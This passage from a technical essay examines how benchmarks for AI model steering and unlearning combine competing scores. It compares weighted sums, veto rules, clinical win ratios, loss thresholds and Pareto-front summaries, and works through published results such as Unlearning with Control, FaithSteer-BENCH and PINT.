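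A weight found this way applies only to the range people had in mind. The representatives considered 0 to 1 relapse, but patients on placebo averaged 1.46 over two years, so the fuller model needed a range of 0 to 2. Nixon and colleagues therefore doubled the weight on relapses. The table shows what would have happened without this change, with the weight on worsening disability fixed at 10.

| Range for relapses | Weight on relapses | Value of avoiding one relapse | Relapses equal to one case of worsening disability |
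|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0 to 2, weight doubled | 14 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0 to 2, weight unchanged | 7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Keeping the weight at 7 would have halved the importance of every relapse, although nobody's view of how much a relapse matters had changed. A benchmark has the same problem whenever it rescales scores to run from the worst method to the best and keeps the same weights as new methods are added.

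The 2012 version of EMA's effects table had columns for the best and worst realistic values of each effect, partly to make these comparisons possible. In its example for the lupus drug Benlysta, the range was 0% to 10% for serious infections and 0% to 2% for allergic reactions. The 2014 version has no such columns, so anyone who wants to add weights must first choose the ranges.

### When is it safe to add values?

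Adding weighted values makes sense only if people's preferences have a certain structure. The EMA credits the theory behind this to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) and considers adding weighted values suitable for most drug approvals.

With three or more criteria, the main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that the amount of one criterion a person would give up for another doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. For natalizumab, the number of injection reactions worth accepting to prevent a relapse would have to be the same whether PML was rare or common.

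Steering can easily violate this condition. A user may accept a slightly less relevant answer in exchange for a stronger concept if the text is fluent. When the text is gibberish, neither relevance nor the concept has any value, but both still raise the score in an additive model.

The condition doesn't require constant exchange rates, because value functions can be curved. Ranking options by a weighted geometric mean gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted sum of logarithms, provided that no score is zero. The same is true of a harmonic mean, with −1/x in place of the logarithm. Both means therefore rank options as additive models do, so developers could set their weights by asking about swings too.

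When outcomes are uncertain, Keeney and Raiffa require a stronger condition for an additive model, called additive independence. People must care only about the probabilities of the outcomes on each criterion, not about which outcomes occur together. Suppose two drugs each cause seizures in 1% of patients and liver damage in 1%, but with one drug the same patients suffer both. An additive model scores the drugs equally. Similarly, averaging each steering rating over all responses doesn't show whether the same responses did badly on several ratings.

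### ELECTRE and the veto

In an additive score, enough relief from relapses can make up for any number of brain infections. ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, can rule out such trades. It compares options in pairs, and option X outranks option Y if two things are true:

- The criteria on which X is at least as good as Y have enough of the total weight, such as 60%.
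- X isn't worse than Y on any criterion by more than a set limit, called the veto threshold.

The weights work like votes, so the size of a lead doesn't matter unless it triggers a veto.

We can apply this to Open-MMUnlearning with equal weights, a 60% requirement and a veto when utility is more than 0.1 lower. GA, which destroyed most of its model's abilities, beats MIP-Editor on forget quality and robustness. Those two criteria have two thirds of the weight, so GA would outrank MIP-Editor, but its utility is 0.385 lower and the veto blocks it. MIP-Editor doesn't outrank GA either, because it is better only on utility.

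The main criticism of outranking is that it may not produce a winner. In the same comparison, MIP-Editor outranks GD, GD outranks UNDIAL, and UNDIAL outranks MIP-Editor, each by two criteria to one. The usual remedy is to treat such a circle as a tie. This one depends on UNDIAL's leads of 0.005 and 0.003 over MIP-Editor, and later versions of ELECTRE let users ignore differences that small. Users still have to choose how small a difference to ignore and where to set the veto threshold, and these choices can change the result.

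### Composite endpoints and the win ratio

Clinical trials also use composite measures. A heart trial might combine death, heart attack and hospital admission into one outcome, counting only the first of these events for each patient. Including more kinds of event lets researchers detect an effect with fewer patients. The main criticism is that a short hospital stay counts as much as a death.

| Outcome | Drug | Placebo |
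|---|---|---|
| Died | 30 | 20 |
| Went to hospital but survived | 100 | 150 |
| Neither | 870 | 830 |

The composite falls from 170 patients to 130, or by 24%, although deaths rise by half.

Pocock, Ariti and colleagues proposed an alternative in *The win ratio* (2012). In one version, researchers compare every patient on the drug with every patient on the placebo. In each pair, the patient who died first during the time that both were in the trial loses. If death doesn't settle it, the patient who went to hospital first loses. If that doesn't settle it, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of pairs the drug wins divided by the number it loses.

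This is a lexicographic rule applied to pairs of patients. Pairs often tie on death because most patients survive, whereas the death rates of whole groups rarely do.

The invented trial has a million pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore dates, so a pair in which both patients died counts as a tie.

| Pairs settled by | Drug wins | Drug loses |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 19,400 | 29,400 |
| Hospital admission | 130,500 | 83,000 |
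| Total | 149,900 | 112,400 |

The win ratio is 1.33, which favors the drug even though more of its patients died. Hospital admissions decided 81% of the pairs that had a winner. The most serious criticism of the method is therefore that a more common, milder event can decide the result even though deaths are compared first.

The ratio also leaves out ties, which make up 74% of the pairs here. The ratio would be the same if 99% of pairs were tied and the rest split in the same proportion, but the drug would then make much less difference to patients. Publishing wins and losses at each step, as in the table, shows both problems.

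A steering benchmark could do the same by comparing a steered response with a prompted response to the same instruction, first on safety, then on fluency, then on the concept. It would need to report the results for each step, because most pairs would probably tie on safety.

### What intervention benchmarks could borrow

An effects table would be easiest to adopt. Many AI papers already report separate scores, but they rarely put the main doubt about each score beside it. For the refusal feature that O'Brien and colleagues amplified in Phi-3 Mini, the entry for false refusals would show that the feature did worse than the system prompt on Wild Guard but better on XSTest.

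Benchmark designers could also ask people for weights. Suppose the operators of a chatbot consider two improvements: cutting harmful answers from 10% to 2% of harmful requests, and cutting false refusals from 8% to 2% of harmless ones. They give the first 100 points and the second 60. Each percentage point of harmful answers is then worth 12.5 points (100/8) and each percentage point of false refusals is worth 10 (60/6), so harmful answers get 1.25 times the weight of false refusals.

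A cross-check like the one for PML would convert these percentages into numbers of requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the operators have weighted one harmful answer the same as about 1,250 false refusals. If that seems too many, they should revise the weights. More people would have to take part than the two in the natalizumab study. The FDA asks for a broad and representative sample when companies submit studies of patients' preferences.

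A veto would be most useful against methods like GA, whose gains come partly from badly damaging the model. It could also stop one method from ranking above another if the first gives many more answers that are severely harmful, however much better it does elsewhere.

A drug regulator has legal authority to decide, and it judges a drug for a particular disease and group of patients. The FDA accepts more risk when patients have no good alternative and less when a drug is meant for healthy people. In Europe, natalizumab is approved only for highly active multiple sclerosis. Benchmarks have no agreed decision maker or agreed use, and borrowing a regulator's method can't supply either.

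A steering benchmark ranks methods for both researchers and companies. Even in the natalizumab study, the question of who was deciding caused trouble. Nixon and colleagues asked the patients' representatives to answer as a regulator would, but the representatives felt unable to and gave their own values instead.

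## Thresholds: fix the acceptable loss, then compare the target effect

A threshold constraint rejects every method that makes a model lose more than a set share of its other knowledge, say 10%, and ranks the rest by target effect. People may agree on that limit even if they can't agree how much forgetting of the target material justifies losing a point of other knowledge. But the top-ranked method can depend on where the limit is, and random error can decide which methods meet it.

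### Unlearning with Control

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed Unlearning with Control, a way to compare unlearning methods that damage a model's other knowledge by different amounts. It weakens each method's effect until the model retains an agreed share of that other knowledge, then compares how much the resulting models have forgotten of what they were meant to unlearn.

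To weaken a method, they mix the weights of the original model, θ₀, with those of the unlearned model, θᵤ:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθᵤ

At α = 0 this is the original model and at α = 1 the fully unlearned one, so α works like a steering strength that developers can adjust after training. A search looks for the largest α at which

R(θ(α)) > τ × R(θ₀),

where R is performance on material the model should keep and τ is the share it must retain. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.95 for Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B.

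They measure both retention and forgetting by extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly from its opening words. They chose it from five measures because it was the most robust overall to attacks such as jailbreaks and brief retraining on the deleted data. Dorna and colleagues also ranked extraction strength first in their tests.

The table shows extraction strength for Llama-2-7B after unlearning ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. Lower scores on the deleted answers mean more forgetting.

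| Method | Retained answers, before mixing | Deleted answers, before mixing | Retained answers, after mixing | Deleted answers, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| GD | – | – | 0.743 | 0.339 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |
| PO | – | – | 0.772 | 0.550 |
| GA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| *Original model* | 0.828 | 0.774 | | |

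KL is GA plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the deleted material, and PO trains the model to answer "I don't know".

Before mixing, KL, RMU and GA seem to forget perfectly and NPO ranks last, but RMU and GA have also wiped out answers the model should have kept. Mixing in enough of the original model to repair GA's damage also restores most of the deleted answers, so GA drops to last and NPO rises to second. Wang and colleagues conclude that GA is still a good basis for unlearning if developers add a term that protects other knowledge. KL, which has such a term, ranks first here, and GD, which also has one, ranks first when the same model must forget two or twenty authors.

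But the mixed models don't all retain the same amount. The 90% limit corresponds to a score of 0.745, but the two leaders, KL and NPO, retain only 87% of the original score, while GA retains 94%. The search may be the cause, because its published version returns the last α it tried even if that α failed the test. The extra loss may have helped KL and NPO, but GA is so far behind that it would probably have ranked below them anyway.

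Unlearning with Control also has the same problem as OpenUnlearning's composite, because it always counts more forgetting as better. Wang and colleagues chose not to use measures that require a retrained model, so they can't tell when a method has forgotten more than such a model would.

### Does the winner depend on the limit?

Wang and colleagues repeated the ten-author comparison with limits of 40%, 60% and 90%, and concluded that the ranking stays the same. That is nearly true for Phi-1.5, where only adjacent methods swap places. But for Llama-2-7B, GA is third of six at the two lower limits and last at 90%, while NPO rises from fourth to second. KL is first at all three limits, tied with GD at 40%.

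NPO's fourth place is partly an artefact. Mixing can weaken an intervention but can't strengthen it, so a mild one may not reach a high loss limit. At the 40% limit, the NPO model still retained 65% of the original score, while the other five retained 37% to 42%.

In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same mixing to test an addition to existing unlearning methods. At each training step, GRU cancels any part of the unlearning update that points against the direction that would improve performance on retained data. The next table gives their results for making Phi-1.5 forget ten authors. The scores are logarithms of a statistical test's result, where 0 would mean that the test finds no difference from a retrained model. The original model scores −28.8.

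| Utility retained | GA | GA with GRU | NPO | NPO with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | **−8.6** | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | **−12.9** |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | **−14.0** |

GRU improves both methods at every limit, but the best combination depends on the limit. GA with GRU leads at 85%, and NPO with GRU leads at 90% and 95%. When the model has to forget twenty authors, NPO with GRU leads at all three limits.

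These results also show a weakness in mixing. Before mixing, NPO with GRU was better than GA with GRU on both forgetting (−0.9 against −5.1) and utility (0.39 against 0.36), yet GA with GRU wins at the 85% limit. That result depends on how the models behave along a straight line between two sets of weights, which may not be the best way to reduce a method's side effects. Gentler training might have given a better model with the same retention. But Wang, Han and colleagues argue that retuning every method to hit a target would take far too much computation, and that models are so sensitive to their settings that even intensive tuning often misses the target.

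### Why strict priorities rarely work

A lexicographic rule needs no limit, but it would lead to bad choices here. If retention is ranked first, the untouched model will usually win, because most interventions lose something. If forgetting is ranked first, KL, RMU and GA tie at 0.000 before mixing, and KL wins because it retains the most of the three. KL therefore beats NPO, even though NPO retained two and a half times as much and forgot only slightly less.

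That tie occurred only because extraction strength can't fall below zero. Exact ties are rare away from the ends of a scale. If two equally good models each had a 60% chance of answering any of 14,042 questions correctly, independently of each other, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 82 questions. They would tie in only about one test in 200, and the second criterion would have an effect only in those ties.

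Treating small differences as ties can leave no winner. Suppose two models tie when their general accuracy differs by less than 1 point, and the stronger target effect breaks the tie. Model A scores 60.0 on accuracy, B scores 59.4 and C scores 58.8, while C has the strongest target effect and A the weakest. B then beats A, and C beats B, but A beats C because their accuracy differs by 1.2 points. A good reason to use a fixed limit in practice is that it can't produce this cycle, because each model passes or fails on its own score.

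### From 1% to 20%

The acceptable loss varies widely between benchmarks. *SAEBench* (2025) tests sparse autoencoders partly by using their features to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model. It keeps only the settings with accuracy above 0.99 on selected MMLU subjects, such as geography and US history, and reports the lowest accuracy they achieve on the dangerous questions. The small model it used, Gemma-2-2B, couldn't reach 99% accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, so the 0.99 limit presumably covers only questions that the model answered correctly before the intervention. *AbsTopK* (2025) applies the same limit.

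Dorna and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 20% because they considered models with larger losses unusable in practice. They applied this limit when testing measures of forgetting, but not when ranking unlearning methods. Applying it to the utility scores in their ranking would exclude GradDiff, whose utility was 0.79. AltPO would then come first, with a forgetting score of 0.63. If the limit were 25%, GradDiff would come first, with a forgetting score of 0.97.

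Setting a limit is a value judgement, just like setting a weight. In Open-MMUnlearning, three limits between 95% and 100% gave three different winners. A limit is easier to discuss, because people can picture a model that has lost a tenth of its knowledge more easily than a weight of 0.4, but that doesn't make 10% the right limit.

### Choosing the strength before checking the damage

*Unlearning with Control* adjusts each method to fit the limit. For steering, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses separate data to choose the strength with the best target effect, keeps that strength fixed, and then applies three tests, called gates.

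| Gate | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Control | The intended answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 more than without steering |
| Utility | Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 percentage points |
| Robustness | The probability of the intended answer stays at 80% or more of its normal value, even in the worst stress test |

The published verdicts cover two steering methods on four models, using multiple-choice questions about refusal. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. CAA, which steers with an average difference in activations, passed the utility gate on every model, while ITI, which gets its vector from a classifier, failed it on all four.

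A composite score would still have ranked one of the eight first. The gates show that none of them is good enough by these standards, which is more useful to a developer deciding whether to steer at all. The utility verdicts are less informative about what ITI could achieve. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 11 points, but its strength was chosen only for its target effect, so a weaker setting might have passed.

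The robustness gate is also flawed, because a combination that performs poorly under normal conditions can pass it more easily. The hardest stress test presented the questions in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. All eight combinations then gave the intended answer a probability of 0.46 to 0.51, about the same as guessing between two options. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed. Its normal probability was the lowest of the eight, at 0.58, so falling to 0.48 still left it with 83% of that value. CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping only 66%, and failed.

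Ding and colleagues applied the robustness gate to the worst stress test result. If they had averaged over the stress tests instead, all eight combinations would have passed.

### Losses inside the limit cost nothing

With a threshold, losses within the limit don't affect the ranking, and no target effect can make up for a loss beyond it. Suppose a company accepts a loss of up to 2 points in general accuracy. Method X has a target effect of 61 and loses 1.9 points, while method Y has a target effect of 60 and loses 0.1. X wins, although most people would probably prefer Y. If X lost 2.1 points, Y would win even if X's target effect were 95.

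Fixing a threshold makes sense when staying well inside the limit has no value. The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition multiplied scores for forgetting and utility, but for speed it only required methods to finish within a time limit. If a method is already fast enough to use, few developers would give up any forgetting to finish ten minutes earlier. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, found that the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable under several variations of the evaluation.

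Lost knowledge is different because each additional point of loss may matter to some user. Unlearning with Control makes the comparison fairer by having every method lose roughly as much as the threshold allows, so that none wins merely by doing more damage than its rivals. But the winning model is then close to the threshold, so a developer who would give up some of the target effect for a smaller loss also needs results at a stricter threshold.

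### Noise near the limit

A method close to the limit can pass or fail by chance. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and at 60% accuracy the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 14,042) ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41 percentage points.

Suppose steering lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 59%, and the largest acceptable loss is 2 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.59 points. The 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about −0.15 to 2.15 points, so we couldn't be confident that the loss was within the limit.

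However, both versions of the model answer the same questions, so the company can compare them question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose steering turns 351 correct answers into wrong ones and 211 wrong answers into correct ones, for a net loss of 140. The standard error of the difference is then about √(351 + 211) / 14,042, or 0.17 points. The interval runs from 0.67 to 1.33 points, so the method clearly meets the limit, even though the two accuracy scores are the same as before.

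*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes paired intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the test questions, keeping each question's results together, and recalculating the difference. The target effect needs an interval because scores on small tests are imprecise. The paper's hazardous chemistry test has only 408 questions, so at 60% accuracy a single score has a standard error of 2.4 points.

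Strict limits are especially unreliable on small tests. With 300 questions that the model originally answered correctly, requiring accuracy above 0.99 would allow only two new errors. Searching over many settings makes this worse, because a few settings whose true loss exceeds the limit are likely to pass by luck, and one of them may have the best target effect.

More questions won't remove the variation that comes from training. In the ten-author comparison on Llama-2-7B, KL leads NPO by only 0.015. Wang, Han and colleagues trained GD with a weight of 2 on retained data in every task. With a weight of 4, GD would have scored 0.090 instead of 0.339 on the deleted answers after mixing. It would also have met the 90% limit and ranked first instead of KL.

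### Setting better limits

Testing at several limits is the most useful improvement, and with mixing it takes little extra work because the models don't have to be retrained. It shows, for example, that GA with GRU is best when the acceptable loss is 15% but not when it is 10%. Researchers should also report the actual loss beside each target effect, so that readers can spot a method like X that wins by a point but whose loss is at the limit.

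To deal with noise, developers can require the whole confidence interval for the loss to lie within the limit. A method whose true loss is exactly at the limit would then pass about 2.5% of the time instead of half the time. This also gives developers a reason to use larger tests, which narrow the interval and make it easier to pass.

The rule becomes stricter with more side effects. If a method has an independent 5% chance of failing each of 11 limits through bad luck alone, it has a 43% chance of failing at least one. Developers who want a separate limit for each side effect therefore need to measure every side effect precisely.

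Researchers should also state their limits before they see the results. Ding and colleagues set theirs once, on data separate from the final tests, and used the same limits for every method and model. But they chose those limits from the distribution of scores on that data. Limits based on how the model will be used would be more convincing. For example, if a company's customers were satisfied with last year's assistant, the company could require the steered model to be at least as accurate.

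## Pareto fronts: show the whole curve, then resist summarising it

With a threshold, researchers can find the best method at one acceptable loss. Repeating the comparison at every possible loss traces each method's whole Pareto front, so readers can apply their own limit. But most people who see a plot of seven curves also want to know which is best, and researchers usually answer by turning each curve back into a single number.

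### Seven methods and 2,400 settings

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, plotted Pareto fronts for their unlearning method, PINT, and six others. A model that has memorised a text can recite it because its internal state at each point encodes which token comes next. PINT makes that state statistically independent of the next token in the text the model should forget, while keeping the state close to its original value on other text. A single weight controls how strongly the model forgets.

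They tried about 2,400 settings across eight benchmarks, about 43 per method on each benchmark, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 chips. Seven of the benchmarks are versions of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The eighth tests whether a model can forget Gaussian poisons, which are random noise that researchers added to some of its training examples. The noise leaves a trace that a statistical test can detect, so checking whether the model has forgotten it doesn't require a retrained model.

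Shkabrii and colleagues turned these results into one number per method as follows:

1. Rescale forgetting so that the original model gets 0 and the target gets 1. The target is the retrained model's score on TOFU and MUSE, random guessing on WMDP, and an undetectable trace on the poisons.
2. Divide utility by the original model's utility. On WMDP, where utility is accuracy on MMLU, first subtract the 25% that guessing would get.
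3. Count any value above 1 as 1.
4. At each level of forgetting, take the highest utility among the settings that forget at least that much. These values form the front.
5. Measure the area under the front. Average the three TOFU areas into one, then average the six resulting values.

For example, in a separate test PINT lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and its MMLU accuracy from 75.2% to 75.0%. PINT's forgetting is (53.0 − 27.6)/(53.0 − 25), or 0.91, and its utility is (75.0 − 25)/(75.2 − 25), or 0.996. A front with only this setting would have an area of about 0.90.

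The cap gives no credit for overshooting the target, as GradDiff did in OpenUnlearning, but doesn't penalise it either.

### An average area of 0.95

PINT's average area is 0.95, and no other method exceeds 0.90. On six of the eight benchmarks, PINT has the largest area or comes within 1% of it. Its lead is greatest on the poisons, where it makes the noise undetectable and keeps 91% of the original utility, compared with 63% for the best of the other methods.

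The average doesn't show where the lead comes from. With six values, a 0.30 lead on one benchmark and ties on the other five would also produce an overall lead of 0.05. A company that wants to remove a copyrighted book should look at the front for MUSE-Books rather than the average.

On the two benchmarks where PINT's area trails another method's by more than 1%, the other method's front must be higher than PINT's for at least some levels of forgetting. The areas don't show whether the two fronts cross, because a method can get a larger area by leading slightly at every level or by leading a lot at some levels and trailing at others.

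The paper's opening chart also rescales the areas on each benchmark so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The gap between the best and worst methods would therefore look the same on a benchmark where the areas run from 0.93 to 0.95 as on one where they run from 0.30 to 0.95.

The cap on utility matters on TOFU, where the fronts of NPO and UNDIAL rise above the original model's utility. Both methods train on retained answers that are also in the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues count any utility above the original model's as 100%, which is reasonable if the goal is to preserve the model rather than improve it. Without the cap, both methods would have larger areas.

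The choice of forgetting measure can change a front even more. On MUSE-News, every method loses at least a third of its utility before it answers questions about the deleted articles as poorly as the retrained model. If we instead measure word-for-word copying in the same runs, PINT matches the retrained model with 91% of its utility left, GradAscent with 83% and RMU with 68%. A publisher worried about copying would see a much better tradeoff than someone worried about the facts in the articles.

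Fronts also leave out any side effect that isn't on an axis. Shkabrii and colleagues published PINT models' answers to three TOFU questions at weak, moderate and strong settings. The moderate setting came closest to the retrained model's level of forgetting, but one of its three answers was gibberish. Gibberish counts as successful forgetting because the forgetting score measures how many words of the correct answer the model reproduces.

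### A larger area can be the worse choice

Suppose method P has two settings. One scores 0.5 on forgetting and 1.0 on utility, and the other scores 1.0 on forgetting and 0.4 on utility. Method Q has one setting, which scores 0.8 on both. P's area is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, and Q's is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| Forgetting required | Best utility from P | Best utility from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
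| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | not available |

P has the larger area, but someone who needs forgetting of at least 0.8 gets a utility of only 0.4 from P, compared with 0.8 from Q. The fronts cross twice, so neither method is better at every level.

The area is the average utility users would get if every required level of forgetting from 0 to 1 were equally common, counting utility as 0 at levels a method can't reach. That is an odd assumption for unlearning, because few people who ask a company to delete their data would accept a forgetting level of 0.1. If we count only levels from 0.5 upwards, Q leads by 0.24 to 0.20.

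With two criteria, this area is also called the hypervolume. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, introduced it as the "size of the space covered" and measured it from zero on every axis. Moving this starting corner, called the reference point, can change which front has the larger area. If utility below 0.4 is excluded, Q leads P by 0.32 to 0.30. With the 20% limit that Dorna and colleagues used, much of the area under an unlearning front may come from models too damaged to deploy.

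Zitzler and Thiele warned that hypervolume may favour fronts that bulge outward and may overrate some solutions. They therefore added a second measure, coverage, which is the share of one method's points that the other's points dominate or equal. Neither P nor Q covers any of the other's points, which correctly shows that neither is better overall.

Adding more scores for each front can't fully solve the problem. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) proved that no finite set of numbers calculated separately for each front can always show whether one front is better than another. "Better" here means at least as good everywhere and not identical. P's larger area proves only that Q isn't better than P. Measures that compare two fronts directly, such as coverage, can avoid this limitation.

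### Good options that no weights can find

Researchers sometimes try to trace a front by maximising a weighted sum of forgetting and utility under many weights, but this can miss good options. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on forgetting and utility. The third is undominated, and for most purposes it is the only usable one. With a weight of w on forgetting, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third model never has the highest sum.

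On a plot, options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. The best option is the last one this line touches as it moves outward. An option in a dent in the front is never the last, because it lies behind the line joining two others. Here the third model would need to score at least (0.5, 0.5) to reach that joining line. A harmonic mean would select it with its current scores, and so would requiring at least 0.3 on each criterion.

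The reverse problem doesn't arise. As the decision analyst Bouyssou notes, any option that wins a weighted sum with only positive weights is undominated.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain a second problem, which occurs even when the front has no dents. Each weight selects the point where the front has a matching slope, so evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points. Suppose the best utility at a forgetting level f is 1 − f⁴. If we try weights on forgetting of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the first selects f = 0, the second selects f = 0.30, and the last three all select f = 1, which is full forgetting with no utility.

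Many unlearning methods, including PINT, minimise a weighted sum of a forgetting loss and a retention loss during training. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) criticises this approach because it can't recover the whole front. The paper also describes the dedicated alternatives as impractical for large models, since they usually calculate several gradients at every step.

PINT's plotted front doesn't necessarily miss good models, because the limitation applies to the training losses, while the plot shows test scores. Shkabrii and colleagues also varied the learning rate. But a gap in a plotted front doesn't prove that no good model exists there. Researchers could look for one by capping one loss and minimising the other.

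### Scores that depend on the competition

Some papers summarise results by comparing each method with its rivals. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) made models forget copyrighted code, insecure code and outdated programming commands. They rejected a simple average of forgetting and utility because the two conflict. Instead, they introduced the Pareto Dominance Ratio, the share of rival methods that a method dominates.

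The paper's own method, PROD, scored 0.418, 0.704 and 0.580 on the three tasks, while the best rival on each scored 0.153, 0.245 and 0.516. With four rivals, the ratio as defined can only be a multiple of 0.25, so these scores probably come from comparing results across many stages of training.

The ratio depends heavily on which rivals are included. The three invented methods from earlier, A (90, 40), B (80, 48) and C (60, 62), all score 0 because none dominates another. If someone adds a worse version of B at (70, 45), B dominates it and rises to 1/3, while A and C stay at 0. Adding a worse version of A at (85, 35) instead would put A first. The ratio also gives a method that every rival dominates the same score of 0 as an undominated method that dominates nothing.

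*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares RASLIK, a way of choosing which training examples a model should forget and which it should keep, with other selection methods. The paper measures each result's Mahalanobis distance from perfect forgetting and perfect retention. This distance scales differences by how much the compared methods vary and allows for correlation between the two criteria.

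The next table covers one test in which Pythia-2.8B had to forget facts about a virtual world. The first two scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. The last column gives a new calculation of the ordinary straight-line distance.

| How the examples were chosen | Deleted answers (lower is better) | Retained answers | Mahalanobis distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
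| At random | 0.440 | 0.506 | 54.3 | 0.66 |
| RASLIK | 0.098 | 0.476 | 55.5 | 0.53 |
| From the correct labels | 0.080 | 0.468 | 56.1 | 0.54 |
| RASLIK, with random examples to keep | 0.153 | 0.470 | 56.3 | 0.55 |
| Similar meaning | 0.421 | 0.485 | 56.4 | 0.67 |
| Keyword search | 0.419 | 0.481 | 56.8 | 0.67 |

Random selection ranks first on the Mahalanobis distance, although it left more than four times as much of the material to be deleted as RASLIK did. The retention scores differ by 0.038 and the forgetting scores by 0.36, so the formula gives small differences in retention much more weight. Near these results, one point of retention offsets roughly 16 points of forgetting. That ratio would change if the comparison included a different set of methods.

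Liu and colleagues recommend using the distance together with Pareto dominance. Here, dominance rules out only one of the six options, and random selection is among the five that remain.

### When nearly everything is on the front

Fronts become less selective as researchers add criteria. If scores on k criteria are unrelated, the chance that one of two methods dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That is 50% for two criteria, 25% for three and about 0.05% for twelve. With 23 methods, as in SteerScope, we would expect about 4 on the front with two criteria, 8 with three and nearly all 23 with twelve. Real scores are often related, so the actual numbers differ, and dominance is even rarer when criteria conflict.

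Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that people often recommend combining criteria into a single score when there are many of them. This makes the search easier but brings back the exchange rates. Setting limits on most of the side effects and plotting only the one or two that matter most would keep the front readable. The limits would also exclude badly damaged models, which can otherwise stay on the front, as GA did in Open-MMUnlearning.

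Random error puts some methods on the front that don't belong there. Suppose one method's true scores are 0.80 on both criteria and another's are 0.79, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second method still has a 42% chance of measuring higher than the first on at least one criterion and so appearing undominated.

A front also collects lucky results, because it keeps the best score at each level. If 43 settings all had a true utility of 0.80 and equally large random errors, the best would typically score about 0.82. Shkabrii and colleagues used the same random seed for every run behind their main fronts, so the fronts don't show how much the results vary between runs. Zitzler and Thiele ran each algorithm 30 times on each problem. Repeating 2,400 settings 30 times each would take about 60,000 GPU-hours, but researchers could repeat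 only the settings on the front and publish the new results.

Extra tuning can raise a front but never lower it, because a bad run doesn't remove a good one. If Q's developers tried one more setting and got forgetting of 0.5 and utility of 0.95, Q's area would rise from 0.64 to 0.715 and pass P's 0.70. On most benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues extended each method's settings until they covered the range from almost no change to the target. This is sensible, but it doesn't give every method the same number of chances. GradAscent had only a learning rate to tune, while SimNPO also had at least three other settings. On the poisons, every method got nine runs, so PINT's large lead there is the most convincing part of the comparison.

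The curve also depends on what each method was tuned for. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's learning rate based on forgetting alone, then plotted the results over the course of training. A lower learning rate might have preserved more utility, but its results would not appear on the curve.

### What a useful report contains

The most useful summary would be a table like the one for P and Q, with the best utility at several levels of forgetting. Each entry should include its range over repeated runs, the settings that produced it and its other side effects. A plot of every tested setting, not only the undominated ones, would show how hard it is to find a good one. Readers also need to know how many runs each method received. If researchers also publish an area, they should state the reference point and the range of forgetting it covers, and report where the leading fronts cross.

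Repeated runs allow a more direct summary. Zitzler and colleagues describe the attainment function, which estimates how likely a method is to reach a given goal. For example, a method might reach both 0.8 forgetting and 0.8 utility in nine runs out of ten. That probability is close to what a company needs to know before paying for an unlearning run.

The company still has to choose how much forgetting to require. A front can show how much utility the company would lose by raising that requirement from 0.8 to 0.95, but not whether the extra forgetting is worth the loss. SteerScope's curves likewise couldn't settle the choice between prompting and stronger steering. If two methods are too close to separate at the chosen level, the company can compare them on something the front leaves out, such as training time. On MUSE, WMDP and the poisons, a training step with PINT takes 1.1 to 1.4 times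 as long as one with GradDiff.
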